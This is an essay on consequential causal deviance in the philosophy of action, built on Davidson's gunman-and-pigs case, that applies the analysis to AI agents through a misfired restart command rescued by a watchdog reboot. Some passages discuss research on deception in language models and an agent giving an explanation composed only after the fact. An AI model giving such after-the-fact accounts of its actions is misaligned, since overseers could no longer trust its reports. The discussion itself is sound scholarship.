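# Consequential deviance: when an intended result comes about by an unintended route

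## The gunman, the pigs and the question to be judged

Consequential deviance is a problem in the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to act and to act intentionally. It arises when someone acts as she meant to and her act causes the result she wanted, but by a route so different from the one she had in mind that it seems wrong to say she brought the result about intentionally. The standard example appears in "Freedom to Act", a 1973 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A man tries to kill someone by shooting at him. The shot misses by a wide margin but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Did the man kill his victim intentionally?

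Davidson credits the case to Daniel Bennett, as does Keil in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* calls the man "Davidson's killer". Davidson brought it up while discussing David Armstrong, who had asked what one must add to "A tried to do x" to get "A did x intentionally". Adding that the trying caused x to happen is not enough. The gunman tried to kill and his trying caused the death, but whether he killed intentionally is still an open question.

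### What is in doubt

Most of the story is undisputed. The man tried to kill. He pulled the trigger because he meant to, and the gun went off as he expected. Without the shot the pigs would have stayed where they were, so the shot caused the death.

Davidson's own views also commit him to saying that the man killed his victim. In "Agency" (1971), Davidson argues that causing a person's death and killing him are the same thing. In his example, a queen pours poison into the king's ear, and once she has moved her hand, she has done everything she needs to do to kill him. Davidson allows for doubt when the causal chain includes a second person's intentional act. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, we may or may not say that Jones killed Clifford. Pigs are not agents of that sort, so this doubt does not apply to the gunman. A reader who would still rather say that the pigs killed the victim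 can ask instead whether the man brought about the death intentionally, which raises the same problem.

The only doubt is whether the gunman killed his victim intentionally. Keil points out that the gunman had not noticed the pigs, and writes, "He wanted the victim's death, but he did not want this death." Most writers on the subject judge that the killing was not intentional. *Action* treats this as clear, and *The Problem of Causal Deviance* (2025) reports the same intuition about a poisoning in which the poison is ineffective and the victim dies anyway. Philosophers have not agreed on why this verdict is right, or on what exactly distinguishes this death from one caused by an ordinary bullet.

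### One action, several descriptions

A well-known example from Davidson helps clarify what the man did. Someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. On Davidson's view, the person has done one thing, which has four true descriptions. He did it intentionally under the description "turning on the light" and unintentionally under the description "alerting the prowler". An action is therefore intentional or unintentional only under a particular description.

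The series starts with a *basic action*, something an agent does directly, not by doing something else. Davidson calls such actions "primitive". For a person, a basic action is a bodily movement, in a broad sense that includes standing still. The man at the switch turns on the light by flipping the switch, and flips the switch by moving his finger, but he does not move his finger by doing anything else. Davidson concluded, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In 1979 he added a note calling the sentence misleading out of context, since moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body. An effect of the movement some way out in the world, such as a lit room or a dead man, is a *distal result*.

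The gunman's basic action is bending his finger. That one movement can also be described in ways that include more and more of what followed, as pulling the trigger, firing the gun, frightening the pigs and killing the man. It was intentional under "firing the gun" and plainly not under "frightening the pigs". "Killing the man" is harder to classify. In the prowler case, we can easily sort the descriptions by the man's wishes and beliefs, because he did not want to alert anybody and did not know that he was doing so. But "killing the man" describes exactly what the gunman wanted to do and believed he was about to do.

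### Why the case troubles the causal theory

The problem mattered particularly to Davidson because he had argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that a reason explains an action only if it also causes it. By a reason he meant a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. The pair has to be a cause because a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not *for* that reason. *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes he could buy there. Either want would make sense of the trip, but if he went for the haircut, then that is the want that moved him.

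The *causal theory of action* grew from this. It holds that behaviour is intentional because mental states cause it. In its barest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a schema, a bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if certain mental states of the agent cause it. Davidson first took these states to be wants and beliefs. Most later causal theorists put an intention between these and the movement, as Davidson eventually did, but this does not affect the example of the pigs.

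The gunman wanted the victim dead and believed that shooting would achieve it. This desire and belief caused his finger to move, and the movement caused the death. The case meets every condition of the simple theory, which therefore implies that the killing was intentional. Davidson concluded that "the causal chain must follow the right sort of route", though he was unsure whether anyone could say in general what the right sort is.

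Keil, following Myles Brand, distinguishes acting intentionally at all from doing some particular thing intentionally, such as killing this man. The gunman did act intentionally, since he pulled the trigger and shot at the victim, so the pigs are no objection to a causal definition of acting intentionally. The case is a counterexample only to a causal definition of doing a particular thing intentionally.

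The problem remains even if we give up the causal theory. Some philosophers hold that we explain actions by citing people's goals, and that such explanations are not causal. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, challenges them with the case of Andy, a basketball player who is terrible at free throws but believes he is good. He hurls the ball wildly, intending to score by that very throw. An onlooker laughs so hard at the attempt that he falls over and hits a switch, which starts a fan that blows the ball into the hoop. Andy's goal explains his throw, and his throw explains the basket, yet something is wrong in the same way as with the pigs. Anyone who distinguishes doing a thing intentionally from merely having it turn out as hoped has to explain the difference, whatever they think about causes.

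### The names for what goes wrong

A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on his rope. He realises that he need only loosen his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. This is *basic deviance*, in which the deviation occurs between the mental state and the bodily movement, so the climber never chose to let go and, unlike the gunman, did nothing intentionally under any description.

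In *consequential deviance* the agent performs the basic action as intended, and the deviation comes afterwards. Barry contrasts this with basic deviance using two versions of one example. Robyn wants a cat off the windowsill and intends to wave her hand in its face. In the basic version, she remembers how violently the cat lashes out, her hand starts to shake with nerves, and the cat sees it shaking and leaps down. In the consequential version, she waves as planned, but the wave brings down a badly fitted ceiling fan before the cat has noticed her hand, and the crash drives the cat off the sill.

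The literature has several sets of names for this pair. Mele (1987), in *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains*, reports the terms Brand introduced in 1984: *antecedential waywardness* for faults on the way to the action and *consequential waywardness* for faults on the way from the action to its effects. In 1994, Mele and Paul Moser called the two *primary* and *secondary deviance*. John Bishop's terms are *basic* and *non-basic*. Davidson spoke of "internal" and "external" causal chains.

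These terms overlap but, as Keil warns, are not strictly interchangeable. Davidson's pair is the most likely to mislead, because it suggests that the agent's skin marks the boundary. Keil cites a case of Ralf Stoecker's in which a would-be doctor tries to cure his own nausea by injecting himself with an inert substance. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. The deviation occurs inside his body, but the case is of the same type as the pigs, because the type depends on whether the deviation comes before or after the basic action.

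A third kind fits neither label. Mele describes Fred, who is taking a multiple-choice test. He first circles his chosen letters on the question sheet and later copies them to the answer sheet. At question 45 he believes that the answer is "bee", which is printed beside the letter "a", but his pencil slips and he circles "b". The right answer happens to be "b". Fred later copies the "b" to the answer sheet, intending to give the right answer, and does so. The accident happened in the formation of the intention he acted on, not between that intention and his action or between his action and the result. Mele calls this *tertiary waywardness*.

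### A restart with the wrong name

None of these cases obviously depends on the agent being human. An AI agent, in the current sense, is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools to do things such as run commands, read files and send requests. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) formalizes this arrangement. The model generates a set of calls C, each pairing a tool with an argument. A separate step executes the calls and returns a set of results, O = Exec(C), to the model. The model's own contribution ends with C, so issuing a call is a natural counterpart to moving a finger, and whatever the call sets off in the machine is, in Davidson's phrase, up to nature.

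Suppose an agent has the task of getting a web service to answer requests again, and it plans to restart the service. It issues a restart command with the wrong service name. The name belongs to another process on the same machine, and the command crashes that process. A watchdog, a program that reboots the machine automatically after this kind of crash, then reboots it. The web service starts afresh during the reboot, and the health check, an automatic test of whether the service answers, passes.

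| | The gunman | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Result wanted | The victim's death | The web service answering again |
| Plan | Hit him with a bullet | Restart the service |
| Basic action | Bending his finger on the trigger | Issuing the restart command |
| What goes wrong | The bullet misses | The command names the wrong service and crashes another process |
| What rescues the attempt | The pigs stampede | The watchdog reboots the machine |
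| Distal result | The victim dies | The service answers and the check passes |

A *misfire* is a call like this one, which the agent issues as intended but which does not have the intended effect. The watchdog is an *environment quirk*, a feature of the system that the agent had not planned for and that causes the misfire to achieve the goal.

The match is imperfect because somebody installed the watchdog to restart the machine after a crash, whereas nobody put the pigs there to kill people whom gunmen miss. The recovery is therefore less of a fluke for the people who run the machine than for the agent, whose plan included neither a crash nor a reboot.

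It also matters that the agent issued the command it meant to issue. The wrong name is a mistake about the machine, much as bad aim is a mistake about where the bullet will go. If the model had settled on one call but emitted another because of some fault in generating it, this would be basic deviance, since the failure would lie between plan and call, as the climber's lies between his wish and the movement of his hand.

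Some readers will object to saying that an AI agent "intended" something. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on deception in language models, adopts Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely fits an action and a reason that produces it. It holds that applying the distinction to a model does not require human-like consciousness, but does require causal evidence that the objective we attribute to the system really organises its behaviour. To its authors' knowledge, no existing experiment on deceptive behaviour settles whether the objective is the model's own or comes wholly from outside. We can judge the web-service case without settling that harder question, because the goal came from whoever set the task, and the judgement requires only that this goal and the plan to restart produced the command.

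### The order of the judgement

Judging either case starts with what the agent intended, and in how much detail, because a route can only be called unintended by comparison with a plan. The second question is how far the actual route can diverge from the plan before the divergence is too much, since hardly anything happens exactly as planned. The third is what the agent knew, because a gunman who had seen the pigs and counted on them would be a different case. The fourth is whether the result came from the agent's skill or from luck. The last is how to judge an agent who notices the error on the way and corrects it, so that the plan changes before the result arrives. Once these questions are answered for a single act, one can consider a full record of an AI agent's work, then the grading of many such records, and then what a model learns when its training rewards them.

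## Establishing what the agent planned

The gunman seems to have killed the man unintentionally because the death did not come about in the way he had in mind. That judgement depends on an account of his plan, and a different account can reverse it. If he intended only that the man should die as a result of what he did, the death went according to plan even though pigs killed the man, but if he intended to kill him with a bullet, it did not.

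### Plans as the contents of intentions

Mele, the source of the case of Fred and his answer sheet, holds that the content of an intention is a plan. In the simplest case, the plan represents only a basic action, such as bending a finger. Otherwise it represents what the agent means to do and how she means to do it. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, adopts this view and illustrates it with a basketball player. Her plan is to square up to the basket, find the rim, aim slightly past its front edge, follow through and score. If she does all of this, her behaviour matches the content of her intention. The plan need not be in words. Shepherd allows for images, and recalls that his own intentions while shooting have sometimes included attending to the feel of the ball on his index finger.

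The more detailed a plan is, the harder it is to match. In Shepherd's example, Becky intends to score "all net", without the ball touching the rim or the backboard. Her ball hits the front of the rim, then the backboard, and drops in. She has nearly carried out her intention, but not exactly, and she would lose a bet on "all net". A player who intended only to score could take the same shot and match her own plan perfectly.

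Plans are also usually incomplete when people adopt them. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman gives the example of his intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday. He has not yet decided when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport. Because of his plan, he has to settle both questions, and his other plans rule out some of the answers. He cannot take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting a friend then, but he could take a cab or a bus afterwards. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) call a plan structurally partial when it settles the end but leaves the means open, as when someone decides to buy a book but not which credit card to use.

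A plan can be incomplete only up to a point. Bratman holds that a rational agent must fill in her plan, as time passes, with sub-plans at least as extensive as she believes she now needs. On Monday the gunman may intend simply to kill his victim, but by the time he pulls the trigger he must have settled on a means. He needs to settle only what he thinks the job requires, so he has to decide where to point the gun but need not have any view about which organ the bullet should pass through. We should judge him by the plan he had when he pulled the trigger, unless he notices an error and revises the plan before the result occurs.

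An example in Bratman (1984), *Two Faces of Intention*, shows that a person can do something intentionally without strictly intending to do it. A skilled player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target with a missile in each. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but he tries for both to improve his chances of hitting one. He hits target 1 through skill, and seems to have hit it intentionally. But if he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since he tried for both in the same way, and it would be irrational to intend two things he knows he cannot do together. Bratman concludes that the player intended neither, though he must have intended something.

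An AI agent that sends two repair commands at once, knowing that only one can take effect, is in a similar position. A record of such an agent's plan should include the results it was trying for, even if it did not expect to achieve all of them.

### How much detail the gunman's plan contained

Suppose the gunman aims at the victim's chest. In one version, the bullet misses but stampedes the pigs, which kill the victim. In another, the bullet goes through the victim's neck and kills him. Most people would say that the gunman killed the victim intentionally in the second version but not in the first. The table shows whether each death fits each of three descriptions of the plan, taken literally.

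| Content of the plan | Death by pigs | Death by a bullet through the neck |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill him" | Fits | Fits |
| "Kill him by firing this gun" | Fits | Fits |
| "Kill him with a bullet to the chest" | Does not fit | Does not fit |

No row gives both of the verdicts we want. The second doesn't exclude the pigs, because the shot caused the stampede, so the man did bring about the death by firing the gun. The third excludes the pigs, but it also excludes the neck wound. By the same standard, nearly every killing would be unintentional, since hardly any bullet lands exactly where the shooter pictured it.

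A description between the second and the third, such as "kill him with a bullet", gives the right verdict on both deaths but fails in other cases. Suppose the bullet misses by a wide margin, ricochets off a church bell and a passing lorry, and hits the victim in the back of the head. He has died from a bullet, as planned, but the killing seems no more intentional than it did with the pigs. If we add "flying straight at him" to the plan, we can still invent a case in which the bullet flies straight but something else is odd.

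We also cannot choose a description of the plan to get the verdict we like, because the content of an intention is a fact about the agent. If the gunman was a marksman who had bet on hitting the chest, then the chest was part of his plan and hitting the neck was a failure, as Becky's shot was, although he still succeeded in killing. If he never thought about where the bullet would land, we should not include the chest in his plan. Accurate descriptions of plans will often be vague about the route, so any test that compares a plan with what happened needs a rule for how closely the two must match.

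### Any means, and means the agent counts on

Some agents do not care how the result comes about. Suppose the gunman hates his victim so much that he would welcome the death however it happened. His plan is still to kill with a bullet, so if the pigs kill the victim instead, he gets what he wanted by a means he never adopted.

The case is different if the plan itself leaves the route open. Suppose a man fires into a narrow canyon full of loose rocks and nervous animals, expecting the shot to kill the person at the bottom one way or another. He chose the shot because it could kill in several ways, including by causing a stampede. A death caused by stampeding pigs would then fit his plan, though one may still doubt whether he had enough control over the outcome to have killed intentionally.

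The case is also easy if the gunman has seen the pigs and counts on them. He fires wide on purpose, the herd bolts and the victim dies, which is murder by an unusual method. In the harder, intermediate case, he notices the pigs, aims at the man and realises that a miss might set them off. It helps to ask whether the pigs affected his choice. If he would have moved closer for a surer shot had there been no pigs, he was relying on them as a backup. If he would have fired from the same spot anyway, he only foresaw what they might do.

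The same distinction applies to AI agents. An operator who writes "get the web service running again, whatever it takes" has permitted many routes, but the agent's plan contains only the ones it relied on when it issued the call.

### Evidence of an AI agent's plan

We can ask a person what he meant to do and compare his answer with how he behaved, but for an AI agent we have a *run*, the full record of its messages, its tool calls and their results. Several parts of this record are evidence of the plan, and each can mislead.

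The agent's instructions are the easiest evidence to find. They usually make clear what the operator wants, but often include little about the route. An agent told to "get the web service answering again" could restart the service, reboot the machine or move the service to another machine. Even when the instructions specify a route, the agent may take another.

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this is better evidence of the planned route. If the agent in our example wrote "the web service has hung, so I will restart it" and then issued the restart command, it is natural to take that sentence as its plan. It matters that the agent wrote this before the call, when it had not yet seen the result, because text written afterwards could be an excuse for that result.

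*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* illustrates the danger with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and to reply only that it has done so. Some turns later, the user asks which number it chose, and the model answers "7". This answer does not prove that the model chose 7 earlier. Suppose we replay the game many times with no randomness in the model's word choice until the final answer. The model is in the same state in every replay up to that point, so if the final answers differ, it cannot have settled on one beforehand. Even with no randomness at all, the question adds text that changes the model's state, so the model may have settled on 7 only after being asked. The same is true of reasons. If someone asks our agent after the run why it crashed the other process, it may reply that it knew the watchdog would reboot the machine, but it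 may have composed this explanation only after the reboot was on the record.

Reasoning written before the call avoids this problem, but it can precede an action without causing it. One check is to edit the reasoning, let the model continue from the edited version and see whether the call changes. If we replace "restart" with "move the service to another machine" and the agent still issues the restart command, the sentence had little effect on the call. There is also some evidence that stated reasoning and behaviour can agree. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", told it that the user would first have to say "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get "monkey" first, and once the user had said it, GPT-4 began steering the user towards "banana". This single demonstration,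 in which the prompt supplied the intermediate step, shows that agreement is possible but not how common it is.

Models usually pick each word partly at random from a list of scored candidates, so a wrong service name in a command may be the model's top-scoring choice or an unlucky draw. The call was a misfire if the wrong name scored higher, and a case of basic deviance if the right name scored much higher but the wrong one was picked by chance. Someone with access to the scores can check which happened.

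To-do lists are useful because they set out steps in order. Bratman and colleagues' 1988 design for an artificial agent stored the plans the agent had adopted separately from the recipes it merely knew about. A language model's list isn't labeled as one or the other. It may be a standard recipe for fixing web services that the agent wrote down and then ignored, so we should check whether the later calls follow it. An entry such as "restart the service" also leaves out what the agent expects to happen in the machine, and it is hard to know whether the agent left this open or just did not write it down.

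The most informative evidence, where it exists, is the agent's prediction of what a call will return. An agent that writes that it expects to lose its connection for a minute while the machine reboots has planned a reboot, while one that expects a message confirming that the web service has restarted has not. But an agent may not make such a prediction unless asked, and asking may cause it to think through a route that it would otherwise have left vague.

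### Testing for intention through behaviour

Ward and colleagues offer a way to find out what an agent intends without relying on its own account. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend its destruction.

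Philosophers who explain actions by goals rather than causes use similar comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mary, who eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would still have eaten it without the taste but not without the health benefit, health was her reason.

The formal definition uses a causal model of the situation as the agent believes it to be. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *setting* is one way in which all the background chance factors could turn out. An agent following policy π intentionally causes a set of outcomes O in a setting e if three conditions hold:

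1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O and, for each variable in Y, a set of settings. The setting e is in the sets for O.
2. There is an alternative policy π′, which the agent could have followed, such that EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed). EU is expected utility, and "with Y fixed" means that in the chosen settings each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π.
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the second condition.

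Y can be larger than O because people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. The third condition excludes by-products, such as the newsletter a donor receives after giving to charity.

Suppose the gunman values the victim's death at 10, cares about nothing else and believes the shot has an 80% chance of killing. Firing has an expected utility of 8, and holding fire has 0. Now suppose he holds fire, but the victim is certain to die in exactly the settings where he believes the shot would have killed. Holding fire is then also worth 8, which meets the second condition. Removing any of those settings brings its value below 8, which meets the third condition, so he intends the death.

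The definition also covers intermediate steps, provided they appear in the agent's causal model. In one of the paper's examples, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to acquire the beans and operate the espresso machine. By the same reasoning, the gunman intends the bullet to hit the victim. The formal definition also gives the usual verdict on the pig case, that he does not kill the victim intentionally. In his model, a miss means the victim survives, so when the bullet misses there is no death for him to cause intentionally. But this works only because we have assumed that we know his model, including the route he had in mind.

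Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention, because the causal models of real AI systems are difficult to examine. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if its policy changes when we change the real situation to guarantee that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent would act optimally under every such change to the situation and departs from its default behaviour only for a strict gain.

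This test works well for identifying an agent's aims. Other researchers had trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put a coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what the agent did, even though it had collected coins reliably in training.

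The test is much worse at revealing the planned route than the intended result. If the gunman learns that his victim has already died, he will put the gun away, which confirms that he wanted the man dead. But he will do the same whether he hears that pigs trampled the man or that someone else shot him through the neck, because the death is all he cares about. Likewise, an AI agent that learns that the web service is already responding will leave it alone, whether it had planned a restart, a reboot or something else.

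Telling an agent about an outcome can also change what it believes or cares about. In another demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

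### Whether AI agents have intentions

Many researchers avoid the word "intention" for AI systems. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan, who warns against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to language models. They also cite a group that defined lying for language models without mentioning intent, because the group found the notion unclear for such models. Others write that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive. The behavioural definition may also be too broad. Under it, a thermostat seems to intend a warm room, because it will not turn on the heating if the room is certain to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, but reply that the better we can model a system as a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to ascribe intent to it.

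On the other side, they argue that GPT-4 adapts its behaviour to changes in its prompt across many kinds of task, and is therefore close enough to the ideal agent in their theorem. Bratman's work suggests a more demanding standard that a machine could still meet. For him, an intention is a state that settles a question, resists reconsideration, prompts the agent to work out the means and rules out conflicting options. We can look for evidence of this in a run by checking whether the agent sticks to its plan when nothing has changed, fills in missing steps and rejects calls that would undo earlier ones. Unlike a thermostat, an agent that does these things has something that plays the role of an intention.

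Those who find even this too much can still judge routes if they read the verdicts differently. They can take "The agent intentionally restarted the service" to mean that a plan to restart it, whether written in the run or inferred from it, produced the call, and that the service came back roughly as planned. This does not imply that the agent wanted anything or deserves blame. If the plan cannot be determined from the run, the verdict has to be conditional. If our agent meant to restart the web service, the reboot was a lucky accident, and if it meant to trigger the watchdog, the reboot was its method.

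## Comparing the actual route with the plan

David Armstrong proposed a test that compares an agent's plan with what happened, and Davidson used the example of the pigs to explain its purpose. On this test, an agent brings about a result intentionally only if the causal chain corresponds, at least roughly, to the reasoning that led him to act. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, that the bullet would enter the victim's body, and that the wound would kill him. The actual chain departed from this reasoning when the bullet missed, so he did not kill the victim intentionally.

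Views like Armstrong's are *plan-matching accounts*. They handle the pig example easily. It is harder to specify how closely the actual route must match the plan, and some results are accidents even when the match is good.

### What it takes to follow a plan

Jerome Shaffer suggested a simple version, which Keil reports as follows: an agent who needs some means to reach an end brings about the end intentionally only if he also brings about the means intentionally. Shaffer was answering a case of Roderick Chisholm's, in which a man who wants to kill his uncle drives recklessly and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The driver did not intentionally run over his uncle, so he did not intentionally kill him. The condition also implies that the killing in the pig case was not intentional, because the gunman's means was to hit the victim with a bullet, which he did not do.

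Keil objects that taking the right steps isn't always enough, because the agent also relies on those steps to cause the result in the way he expects. In a made-up case, a poisoner gets his victim to swallow a drug, as planned. The drug is harmless, but its smell attracts a wasp, and the sting kills the victim. The poisoner intentionally carried out the step he planned, but the death is still an accident.

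Myles Brand's version covers the whole course of the action. Mele quotes his condition that a person does something intentionally if it is an action and, in doing it, he follows a plan that includes doing it. If the gunman planned only to kill the man by firing the gun, he arguably followed his plan, so the condition wrongly counts the killing as intentional. The pigs would not fit a more detailed plan, but the killing could still be intentional for some other reason, because Brand's condition is only a sufficient one. To show that the killing was not intentional, we need a further claim, which Mele finds in Brand, John Searle and Irving Thalberg, that an action is intentional only if it roughly fits the agent's idea of how he will perform it.

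"Following a plan" is also hard to define for events beyond the agent's reach. Searle required the content of the intention to remain effective at every stage. Keil replies that the agent can do nothing to keep his intention effective once the causal chain has left his body, because the bullet flies too fast. After firing, a gunman cannot follow his plan in the sense of steering events towards the death, and his expectations about their course can only turn out right or wrong.

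### Mele and Moser's analysis

In 1994 Mele and Paul Moser published a fuller account, which Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, still considers the most detailed and convincing analysis of intentional action. On their view, a person does something intentionally if and only if she meets four conditions:

1. She does it, and her doing it is an action.
2. In doing it, she suitably follows, and so is guided by, a plan that is part of her intention.
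3. Either the process by which she does it does not diverge significantly from the process that her evidence, on balance, makes much the most probable, or her doing it manifests a suitably reliable skill at doing it in that way.
4. In her circumstances, the route she follows is a means from which one could reliably predict success, and this is because she has suitably reliable control over whether she succeeds.

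The gunman meets the condition about action if killing someone is the same as causing that person's death, as Davidson held. It is unclear whether he meets the condition about following a plan, because Mele and Moser, like Brand, do not define "following."

The gunman clearly fails the condition about evidence and skill. Everything he knew pointed to death from a bullet wound, but the victim was trampled by pigs. He also showed no skill, since he missed by a wide margin and had no practice at killing people by stampeding animals. This condition improves on Brand's account because the verdict no longer depends on how much detail the plan contained. Even if he planned only to kill the man by firing the gun, his evidence supplies the route that the plan leaves out.

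Mele and Moser's prediction condition requires that an imagined observer who knows the agent's accurate evidence and how skilled she is could reasonably predict success. A bad shot fails this condition too. A marksman who misses just this once might meet it, since an observer would have expected him to kill, but the death would still diverge from his evidence.

Mele and Moser illustrate the condition about evidence with Ann, who works at an orchestra hall. Wearing white gloves, she gives men blue admission slips from her left pocket and women red ones from her right, without looking. One slip in her left pocket is really white litmus paper that turns blue when a human hand touches it. She gives it to Harry, and his hand turns it blue, so he ends up with the right slip. Her plan to hand every man a slip from the left pocket went perfectly. But her evidence indicated that the slip was blue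 before Harry touched it, and they trace the coincidence to that mismatch.

Shepherd thinks we do not need a separate condition about evidence. In his view, bad evidence matters because it leads to bad plans, which succeed less often, so we can count it as a loss of control. This does not seem to capture what was odd about Ann's success, which is that her plan worked for a reason she knew nothing about. Any bare hand would have turned that paper blue, so in those circumstances her plan would have worked nearly every time.

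The condition about control addresses a different problem from whether the actual route matched the plan. Mike will win $20 if he rolls anything except two sixes with a pair of fair dice, and he rolls a seven. His chance of success is 35 in 36, and the result comes about just as he expected. Mele and Moser deny that he intentionally rolls something other than two sixes, because he has no control over how the dice land. Shepherd disagrees and argues that reliability is the most we can require of anyone, including a skilled basketball player whose good shots sometimes miss.

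### Which departures matter

Mele and Moser's analysis allows any divergence that is not "significant", but leaves open how to tell which divergences are. Keil reports a clearly harmless example from Carl Ginet, in which a footballer kicks the ball hard towards the goal and it goes in despite a slight deflection by the goalkeeper. Keil and Ginet agree that the player scored intentionally. Three made-up cases fall between this one and the pigs.

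- A man pushes his victim off a high bridge, expecting him to drown. The victim hits a stone pier and dies before he reaches the water.
- A gunman's shot goes wide, bounces off a wall and hits the victim.
- A gunman fires at a man standing near a cliff. The man jumps aside, the bullet misses, and he falls over the edge.

Most people would probably say that the man on the bridge killed his victim intentionally, but would hesitate to say the same in the wall and cliff cases. The table applies three possible tests to all five cases.

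| What happened | Could the agent have foreseen it? | Was it the kind of process he expected? | Would he have gone ahead if he had known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goalkeeper touches the ball | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The victim hits the pier | Yes | Yes for a fatal fall, no for drowning | Yes |
| The bullet bounces off the wall | Perhaps | Yes for a bullet wound, no for a straight shot | Depends on his other options |
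| The victim falls off the cliff | Yes, if he saw the edge | No | Depends on his other options |
| The pigs trample the victim | No | No | Depends on his other options |

Foreseeability gives the expected answer for the footballer, the bridge and the pigs. Keil observes that in the classic cases the interfering event was unforeseen and perhaps unforeseeable. However, we can foresee many things that we do not bring about intentionally. Someone who buys a lottery ticket knows that she might win, but if she does, she has not won intentionally. Likewise, a gunman who noticed the pigs, dismissed them and then missed could have foreseen the stampede, but the death would still be a fluke.

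The kind of process is a worse guide, because we can sort processes into kinds in many ways. The death on the pier differs from the man's plan if drowning and hitting stone are different kinds, but matches it if both count as fatal falls from a bridge. With a still broader kind, such as death from the effects of a gunshot, even the case of the pigs would match its plan. The test therefore needs a rule about which kinds to use, and this is the same problem as deciding how much detail belongs in the plan.

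Christoph Lumer tests the agent's attitude by considering whether he would have acted in the same way or changed his plan had he known about the complication beforehand. Keil adopts the test because it fits his view that the evidence of deviance is an agent's sincere statement, "I didn't mean to do it like that." The footballer would have taken the same shot, so he scored intentionally.

The problem with Lumer's test is that its result can depend on what else the agent could have done. Suppose someone tells the gunman that his bullet will miss but that the pigs will kill his victim. He may prefer a surer shot if he has time to move closer, but he will gladly fire if this is his only chance. The test then gives opposite results for the two gunmen, although neither actually knew about the pigs and both deaths were equally accidental.

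A better guide is the agent's reason for expecting his act to work. The man on the bridge expected the fall to be fatal, and it was, so it hardly matters whether the pier or the water killed the victim. But suppose the bridge is low, and he pushes the victim off only because he knows the victim cannot swim. If the victim then dies by hitting his head on the pier, the death looks much more like luck, because the man was relying on him to drown. The footballer relied on hitting the ball hard and accurately, and he did. The gunmen at the wall and the cliff relied on their aim, which failed. The cliff case is less clear, though, because the victim was escaping from the attack itself.

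The same question applies to the AI agent that tried to restart a web service and caused a reboot. It expected its command to work because it falsely believed that the command named the web service. The service recovered for a reason that played no part in the agent's choice.

### A match that is still an accident

Mele argues that matching a plan is not enough to make a result intentional. In his example, Fred circles "b" by a slip of the pencil and later copies the letter to his answer sheet. When he fills in the sheet, his plan is to give the right answer to question 45 by filling in the space under "b". He does this, and "b" is the right answer, so his action meets Brand's condition. But Mele holds that Fred no more gave the right answer intentionally than a student who runs out of time and fills in spaces at random.

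This is a case of tertiary waywardness, so the deviance does not come from an odd route between action and result. Under the rules of the test, filling in the space under "b" is giving the correct answer, rather than starting a series of events that leads to it.

One could defend Brand's condition by supposing that Fred had a longer plan, which was to copy the letter beside the answer he favoured. He would then not have followed his plan, because he favoured "bee", which is beside "a". Mele replies that Fred may have had only the simple plan in mind when he reached question 45, and that a single possible case is enough to refute a claim about what suffices for intentional action.

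Fred's case is a weaker objection to a test based on what the agent relied on. He expected "b" to be right because he mistook the circle for a record of his earlier judgement. Mele and Moser's later analysis seems to exclude him for a similar reason, since his evidence was that he was giving the answer he had worked out, but he was giving a different one. To apply their analysis, we have to look at how the agent arrived at his plan as well as how he carried it out.

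An AI agent that keeps notes can make Fred's mistake. Suppose it concludes that server 12 needs a restart but writes "server 21" in its notes. An hour later it reads the note and restarts server 21, which happens to be the server that was failing. In the last part of the run, the plan, the call and the result all match. A reviewer would find the error only by reading back to the point where the agent wrote the note.

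### Succeeding with a mistaken idea of the route

A result can also be intentional without a close match between the plan and the actual route. People took aspirin for headaches for decades before anyone knew how it works. Those who had a theory about it were mostly wrong, but they still relieved their headaches intentionally. They relied on aspirin's sound record of stopping pain.

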